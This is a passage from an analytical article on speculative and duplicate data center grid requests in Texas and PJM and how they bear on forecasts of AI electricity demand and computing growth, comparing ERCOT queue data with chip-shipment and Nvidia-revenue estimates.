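Only base load goes into the corrected forecast. ERCOT will offer the projects it studies a certain amount of power for each year from 2028 to 2032. Developers must then sign agreements and commit money, or ERCOT automatically removes their projects and restudies the grid without them, according to the *CEO Update* for the June board meeting (Vegas, 2026). *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) puts the required security at $50,000 per megawatt, or $15 million for a 300-megawatt data center.

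In April, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 gigawatts of requests through 2033. Developers of 321 gigawatts had not submitted any study, 93.7 gigawatts were under review, and 22 gigawatts had met the study requirements. Another 3.2 gigawatts had permission to draw power but were not yet operating, and only 5.9 gigawatts were energized.

Most of the requests are for later years, so the share energized so far, 5.9 of 445.8 gigawatts or 1.3%, doesn't show how much of the requested power will be built. In their April submissions, utilities expected 243 gigawatts of large load by 2032, with less than 5% of it due in 2026. The comparison is also uneven because ERCOT (2026) counts an energized site by the most power it has ever drawn, while the queue counts what developers requested. At ERCOT's earlier ratio of 49.8% between power drawn and power requested, the 5.9 gigawatts would correspond to about 12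 gigawatts of requests.

ERCOT expected a little over 100 gigawatts to qualify for Batch Zero. By late July it had found about 205 gigawatts eligible (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). About 65 of these were eligible as base load and 114 as studied load, and ERCOT had not yet decided on the other 25. Enverus had estimated in June that only 21.7 gigawatts would qualify.

Much of the gap probably exists because Enverus and ERCOT counted different things. Enverus started with its own list of 197 projects, while ERCOT sorted 688. Enverus was also trying to predict which projects would be included, whereas ERCOT's 205 gigawatts had passed only a preliminary check. It is hard to tell whether the number was larger because developers were more serious than expected or because the preliminary check was too easy. The commitments that ERCOT will demand after the study should help show which.

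Using base load could still make the corrected forecast too high or too low. Adding all 65 gigawatts to the 111 that ERCOT forecast for 2032 without new large loads would give about 176, less than half of the April figure. That sum would double-count any base-load sites already operating. Batch Zero tests whether a project is ready, not how much of its allocation it will use, so the sum would also be too high if data centers draw only half of theirs. But it leaves out every studied project, some of which will surely be built by 2032.

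### The governor's audit

On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a full audit of data center requests before any more could proceed. *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026) reports that projects could lose grid access if they failed to disclose information about their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community. Some of this information has little to do with whether a project is real, so a failed audit would not prove that a data center was phantom.

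The audit also delayed some projects that were almost certainly real. ERCOT (2026) paused permission to draw power for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen sites due by the end of 2026 had finished all the other steps. Their combined demand was expected to reach 6.6 gigawatts within five years, more than the total for all large loads that ERCOT had counted as energized in April.

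ERCOT sent utilities its conditional classifications on September 3 (ERCOT, *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers*, 2026). It did not give totals in gigawatts, and developers could dispute the results. The audit covers around 300 proposals and includes site inspections for some projects due to start before April 2027. ERCOT will disqualify any that fail or do not respond. Its verification report is due on December 10, a week before the commission meets, and ERCOT recommended withholding the corrected forecast until the classifications are final.

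### How much Texas data centers draw

ERCOT also commissioned a forecast based mainly on a commercial database of announced data centers rather than on the queue. *Predicting the Unpredictable*, a study by the consultancy DNV and ERCOT (Rosenberg, Goldberg and colleagues), examines 41 of the database's 407 Texas listings and 40 of 244 interconnection requests. The team searched news reports, permits, satellite images and regulatory records for evidence that the projects were going ahead, and interviewed developers.

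The team concluded that a large portion of the announced projects would probably be completed, most of them in 2027 and 2028. This is a serious problem for a strong version of the phantom argument, that most data centers in the news will never be built. The interconnection requests looked worse. The team judged that its sample of 40 contained most of the viable projects among all 244, so few of the other 204 can have looked viable. Many of the large projects due from 2027 onward also lacked the information needed to check them. An announcement therefore seems to be better evidence of a real project than a request is, although the team was judging how likely projects were to be completed, not counting finished buildings.

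One estimate of how much power completed data centers would use comes from meter data for 54 Texas sites up to August 2025. The sample had 28 cloud data centers, 13 cryptocurrency mines, seven data centers that rent space to tenants and only six built for AI. After about two years of operation, the average site's maximum draw leveled off at 40% to 50% of the power it was authorized to draw. The peak on a typical day was lower, at around 20% in the first three years and later rising to 30%.

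The 40% to 50% range is close to ERCOT's earlier 49.8%, but it may not apply to AI data centers. It comes from sites that had operated for at least four and a half years, so they opened by early 2021, before the generative AI boom. If AI data centers use a larger share of their connection capacity, a forecast based on the older sites will be too low.

The study expects data centers to draw 14.1 gigawatts when the Texas grid peaks in 2035, up from 2.8 in 2025. The 2035 figure would be 9.2% of the average monthly system peak. In the high case, the draw reaches 17.4 gigawatts. The main forecast assumes 48 gigawatts of installed data center capacity, so the draw at the peak would be about 29% of capacity. The share is lower than 40% to 50% partly because sites reach their maximums at different times and cryptocurrency mines cut back when the grid is under strain.

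The forecast of 14.1 gigawatts might be too low for two reasons besides the shortage of AI sites in the sample. First, the team measured draw as a share of the authorized connection but multiplied that share by installed capacity. A site with a 100-megawatt connection, 60 megawatts of equipment and a draw of 45 megawatts uses 45% of its connection but 75% of its equipment. Multiplying 60 by 45% would give 27 megawatts instead of 45. Second, the forecast assumes that Texas will win a declining share of national growth, based on a single year of changes in the database. The team removed duplicates less carefully in other states, so phantom projects there could make the Texas share look too small.

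The paper's text says ERCOT earlier forecast 37.9 gigawatts of data center load for 2030, but a summary chart lists that figure beside the study's forecasts for 2027. The text is almost certainly right, because it describes the load as 27% of the system peak, and 37.9 gigawatts is 27% of the 138.9-gigawatt peak that ERCOT forecast for 2030 but 36% of the peak it forecast for 2027. The figure is also closer to the sum of each site's own maximum than to the sites' combined draw at the system peak, so it is not directly comparable with the 14.1 gigawatts.

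A third forecast, from the consultancy Ascend Analytics, is that peak demand in Texas will reach 120 gigawatts in 2030, below ERCOT's discounted forecast of 139. Utility Dive reports that Ascend assumed a 55.4% success rate, the same as ERCOT's, so its forecast is not an independent estimate of how many projects fail. Ascend thinks the main limit is how fast companies can build power plants, so some of the demand its forecast leaves out would be real.

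### PJM and the price of a wrong forecast

PJM has no queue for loads, so it depends on its utilities to find duplicate requests. It lowered the near-term part of its forecast in January 2026, but one cannot tell from the lower total how many duplicates PJM removed.

Texas has no capacity market, but PJM holds auctions to pay power plants to be available in a future year. Winning plants in the same area generally receive the same price, so a small amount of phantom demand in the forecast can raise the price of all the capacity PJM buys.

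In a simplified example, PJM needs 100 gigawatts and pays $200 per megawatt per day, or $7.3 billion a year. Phantom projects add 5 gigawatts to the forecast, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers. The price rises to $250 and the annual bill to about $9.6 billion. Less than $0.5 billion of the increase pays for the extra 5 gigawatts, while $1.8 billion comes from paying more for the first 100. PJM has capped prices in recent auctions, which can limit the increase, but customers pay for the extra capacity even if the data centers never open.

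## What the overcount means for forecasts of AI computing power

Duplicate requests can inflate a utility's load forecast, but many of the best-known forecasts of AI's power demand do not use requests. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, starts with the servers and AI chips that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship. It multiplies their number by the average power each one draws, then adds cooling and other overheads. A developer who applies to four utilities for one data center buys chips for only one data center, so the three surplus requests do not affect the forecast.

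The laboratory's latest *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) puts American data centers' electricity use at 192 terawatt-hours in 2024 and projects about 649 in 2030, or 11.8% of the national total. (A constant draw of one gigawatt uses a terawatt-hour in about six weeks.) The previous edition, from 2024, projected only as far as 2028, when it expected the share to be 6.7% to 12%.

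The research group Epoch AI multiplies the number of AI chips sold by their maximum power rating, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA) uses broadly the same method. The investment bank TD Cowen also started from chip shipments, while the research organization RAND extrapolated the growth in computing.

| Estimate | Main input | Result |
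|---|---|---|
| American utilities combined, 2025 | Customer requests, discounted | About 90 GW of growth from 2025 to 2030 |
| TD Cowen, 2024 | Chip shipments | 65 GW of growth by 2030 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2026 | Server and chip shipments | 649 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, 2025 | Server and chip shipments | About 430 TWh in the US in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Chip sales | About 30 GW to run all AI chips sold worldwide through 2025 |
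| RAND's early high case | Growth in computing | 347 GW for AI in 2030 |

Only the utilities' total includes duplicate requests directly. It is less clear whether forecasts from market analysts such as BloombergNEF and McKinsey include them. Such analysts often combine utilities' data with information from developers, so some duplicates could reach their forecasts.

Forecasts can also be badly wrong for reasons other than phantom data centers. Schneider Electric, which sells electrical equipment to data centers and would benefit from high demand, called RAND's figure of 347 gigawatts "extreme", Utility Dive reported. Schneider's own scenarios for AI in 2030 ranged from 16.5 to 65.3 gigawatts. The IEA and Berkeley laboratory forecasts differ by more than 200 terawatt-hours, mostly because they assume different numbers of chips. EPRI's 2026 scenarios run from roughly 390 to 800 terawatt-hours,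 a range that includes both forecasts.

Chip forecasts change quickly too. Smith and colleagues found that market researchers had cut their estimates of AI chip shipments in 2030 by as much as half, while raising their estimates of revenue. The market researchers now expect companies to buy fewer but more powerful and more expensive chips.

### Utilities' forecasts against chip shipments

*Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that utilities overstate data center growth by roughly 25 gigawatts. It compared the utilities' forecast of 90 gigawatts with TD Cowen's 65 and with a database that listed about 60 gigawatts of data centers scheduled to open by 2029. The consultancy that produced the report, Grid Strategies, had an outside sponsor for it. The report also calls for more transmission lines, so Grid Strategies had little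 reason to play down growth.

Neither benchmark is strong. TD Cowen published its estimate in May 2024, more than a year before the comparison, and the database may miss some projects. Other analysts' forecasts are also well below 90 gigawatts, but those that use utilities' data are not a fully independent check.

The Berkeley laboratory's newer numbers allow a better comparison with TD Cowen's figure. Growth from 192 to 649 terawatt-hours would raise the average draw of American data centers by about 52 gigawatts. Duke Energy assumes in its planning that new large loads will average 80% of their own peak, and Dominion reported 82% for its large data centers. At 80%, an average increase of 52 gigawatts would mean a peak increase of 65, the same as TD Cowen's figure. The laboratory's lowest and highest cases, 521 and 843 terawatt-hours, would mean peak increases of about 47 and 93 gigawatts.

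The utilities' 90 gigawatts is therefore near the top of what chip shipments could support, and it covers five years of growth rather than six. But the laboratory did not model shortages of grid power, so its forecast could be too high if data centers cannot get connected.

The utilities' forecasts also depend on growth speeding up soon. They imply that American electricity use will rise 5.7% a year from 2025 to 2030, but the federal Energy Information Administration expects growth of only 2% a year in 2026 and 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Solar generation expected to grow 21% this year, 18% in 2027*). If that is right, use would have to grow about 8% a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' forecasts, close to the 8.5% average of the 1950s.

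Phantom requests are only one possible reason for the gap. Late projects would also create one, as would forecasts that assume data centers run near their maximum all year. John Wilson of Grid Strategies told Utility Dive that some forecasts assume unrealistically steady use, although he still thinks significant growth is likely.

### Could the world make enough chips?

A forecast of data center power is too high if the world cannot make enough chips to use that power. London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) applies this test to the United States. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which has challenged the permit for gas turbines at xAI's Memphis data center, paid for the study. The calculation has four steps:

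1. The consultancy added up data center forecasts covering 77% of the American power sector, using the low case where there was a choice. They showed 57 gigawatts of growth from 2025 through 2030.
2. It estimated that each AI chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, needs about 1.5 kilowatts in 2025 and 1.75 by 2030.
3. It divided the growth by the power per chip. The United States would need about 5.8 million new chips a year.
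4. It estimated how many AI chips the world could make, starting from 3.85 million in 2023 and reaching 7.9 million in 2030.

Six years of the world's chips could use only 63 gigawatts, so the 57 gigawatts in the American forecasts would require about 90% of them. The United States has less than half of the world's data center capacity. If it got half of the chips, they would use about 32 gigawatts.

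The logic is sound, but the estimate of chip production now looks much too low. London Economics International expected the world to make about 4.6 million AI chips in 2024. Smith and colleagues use market data showing just over 7 million shipments that year for the American market alone, rising to 19 million in 2030. Part of the difference is due to Smith and colleagues including custom chips designed by companies such as Google and Amazon. London Economics International also applied growth rates for the whole semiconductor industry, although AI chip production can grow faster than the industry by taking factory capacity from other products.

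If annual shipments grow steadily from 7 to 19 million chips, they will total about 78 million from 2025 through 2030. At London Economics International's figure for power per chip, those chips could use about 130 gigawatts. This is too high for the United States, because some of the custom chips go abroad and some older chips will retire. But even half would be enough for the 57 gigawatts, so chip supply is no longer a good reason to reject the utilities' forecasts.

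### What Nvidia's sales imply

Nvidia's revenue provides a rougher check, but a more useful one for testing the grid queues. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), the company took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026. About 93% of that, or $108 billion, came from data centers. At that rate, data centers would spend $431 billion on Nvidia's products in a year.

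The number of gigawatts this represents depends on how much a data center spends on Nvidia's equipment for each gigawatt it can draw. The table shows the result for three assumed amounts and compares each with the 1,066 gigawatts of American data center requests that Wood Mackenzie counted.

| Assumed spending per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year | Years of sales needed to fill the queues |
|---|---|---|
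| $20 billion | 22 | 50 |
| $30 billion | 14 | 74 |
| $40 billion | 11 | 99 |

These figures assume that sales stay at the current rate, but Nvidia's revenue has just doubled in a year. If its data center sales kept doubling every year, at $30 billion per gigawatt, Nvidia would have sold enough to equip all the capacity in the queues during the seventh year. By then it would be selling nearly $28 trillion of equipment a year.

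The check leaves out other chip makers, whose sales would shorten the wait. The wait would be longer if the check accounted for customers who replace old chips without needing more power, and for customers outside the United States, who supplied 53% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2025. A change in chip prices could lengthen or shorten it. But even if the combined error were a factor of five, the queues would still hold at least ten years of purchases at today's rate.

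The utilities' forecast passes the same check more easily. It averages 18 gigawatts a year, which is within the table's range. But to reach that, the United States would have to get most of Nvidia's output, or other chip makers would have to supply much of the rest.

### How fast data centers are growing

Data center capacity is still growing. Rosenberg and colleagues found that installed capacity in the United States rose by 13.1 gigawatts, or 42%, between August 2024 and the end of July 2025. Capacity under construction or in planning rose by 113.1 gigawatts over the same period, nearly nine times as much. Actual demand probably rose by less than installed capacity, because the installed figure counts the power the equipment could draw, and some of the increase may come from existing sites that were newly added to the database. S&P's 451 Research forecast a 22% increase in data centers'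 demand for grid power in 2025.

Computing power is growing faster than electricity use because newer chips do more calculations per watt. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

More recent reports show the expansion continuing. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) describes new IEA figures that include $4 trillion of spending and 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Projected sites can still fail, so the 50 gigawatts is weaker evidence than the 13.1 gigawatts already installed. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) modeled demand growing 30% faster through 2030 than in their previous outlook because of the industry's momentum.

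Companies are also making capital investments in AI of close to $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Money a company has already spent on chips and buildings is much better evidence of its intentions than a $100,000 grid application.

### Do phantom requests show that AI is a bubble?

Levy linked doubtful power forecasts to the fear of an AI investment bubble. Joe Bowring, who heads the independent market monitor for PJM's region, told him that nobody had looked carefully enough to know "what's speculative, what's double-counting, what's real". His remark is a good reason to distrust the power forecasts, but it was not about whether people want AI.

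AI investment is a bubble if customers will never pay enough for AI to justify what companies spend on it. Duplicate requests are poor evidence of a bubble, because developers file them mainly to improve their chances of getting power. Requests from land speculators are somewhat better evidence, because overheated markets attract speculators, though real shortages do too.

Showing that there is a bubble would require evidence about AI companies' revenue, their costs and how much of their equipment sits idle. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so idle data centers look unlikely for now. But customers may not pay enough, and investors could still lose money even if the data centers are all real and busy.

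### Will computing power grow more slowly?

Phantom requests are a reason to lower a forecast of computing power only if the forecast depends on grid requests. You's estimate is based on chip sales, so removing all duplicate requests from the queues would not change it.

If the true figure is 65 gigawatts, a forecast of new computing power made by converting the utilities' 90 gigawatts into chips has to be cut by 28%. When new capacity doubles every nine months, that cut is equivalent to a delay of a little over four months. The correction would matter much more if growth were already about to slow for some other reason.

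Money is a more plausible reason to doubt that AI computing power will keep scaling. Epoch AI argues that continued scaling would require the overall construction of computing capacity to accelerate, which would take "dramatic economic changes" because spending is already near $1 trillion a year. This argument doesn't depend on how many grid requests are speculative.

### Will power limit AI?

Electricity could still run short even if demand is overstated, because 65 gigawatts of growth is a lot to supply. The United States built 888 miles of high-voltage transmission lines in 2024, while a federal study called for about 5,000 miles a year even before the latest growth in demand. Arshad (2026) reports in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* that data center power demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%.

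A national power surplus also does little for a developer in a region where power is short. Wilson and colleagues list Northern Virginia, Silicon Valley, Dallas, Phoenix and Chicago as markets where power is already constrained. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg note in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* that many of the largest requests are concentrated in a few utilities' territories. If a phantom project in Ohio disappears, the spare power may be of no use to a real project in Virginia.

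The grid looked more reliable in 2026. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn't Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which monitors the grid's reliability, identified no high-risk regions for the summer. But analysts told Larson that the relief would last only until more data centers arrive, so one calm summer is weak evidence about the grid in 2030.

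Phantom requests can even make the shortage worse by delaying real projects. Suppose a utility can study ten requests a year and receives 40, of which ten are real. If it studies them in random order, it needs four years to finish, and a real project waits about two years on average. Without the 30 phantom requests, the average wait would be six months. Some utilities can study many requests at once, which would shorten the delay, but each phantom request still takes engineers' time.

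### Data centers with their own power plants

Some of AI's growth may never appear in a grid queue. Long waits for grid connections have made behind-the-meter generation, which is power that a customer produces at its own site, more attractive. Wilson and colleagues cite a Wood Mackenzie finding that only 9% of planned data centers include on-site generation, but that these account for a third of planned capacity. Their examples include a Pennsylvania campus with about 4.5 gigawatts of planned gas power and a Utah project with about 4 gigawatts of gas and batteries.

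These plans may fail too, and gas turbines are scarce. London Economics International noted in 2025 that the manufacturer GE Vernova expected its order backlog to stretch into 2028. A site with its own turbines can still appear in a utility's forecast if it also wants a grid connection for backup.

On-site power makes cancelled requests harder to interpret. If a developer withdraws a 500-megawatt request and installs gas turbines instead, the utility is right to remove 500 megawatts from its forecast, but a forecast of computing power should still include the project because the developer needs the same chips. The Berkeley laboratory's method handles this case correctly because it counts the electricity that equipment uses, whether or not that electricity comes from the grid.
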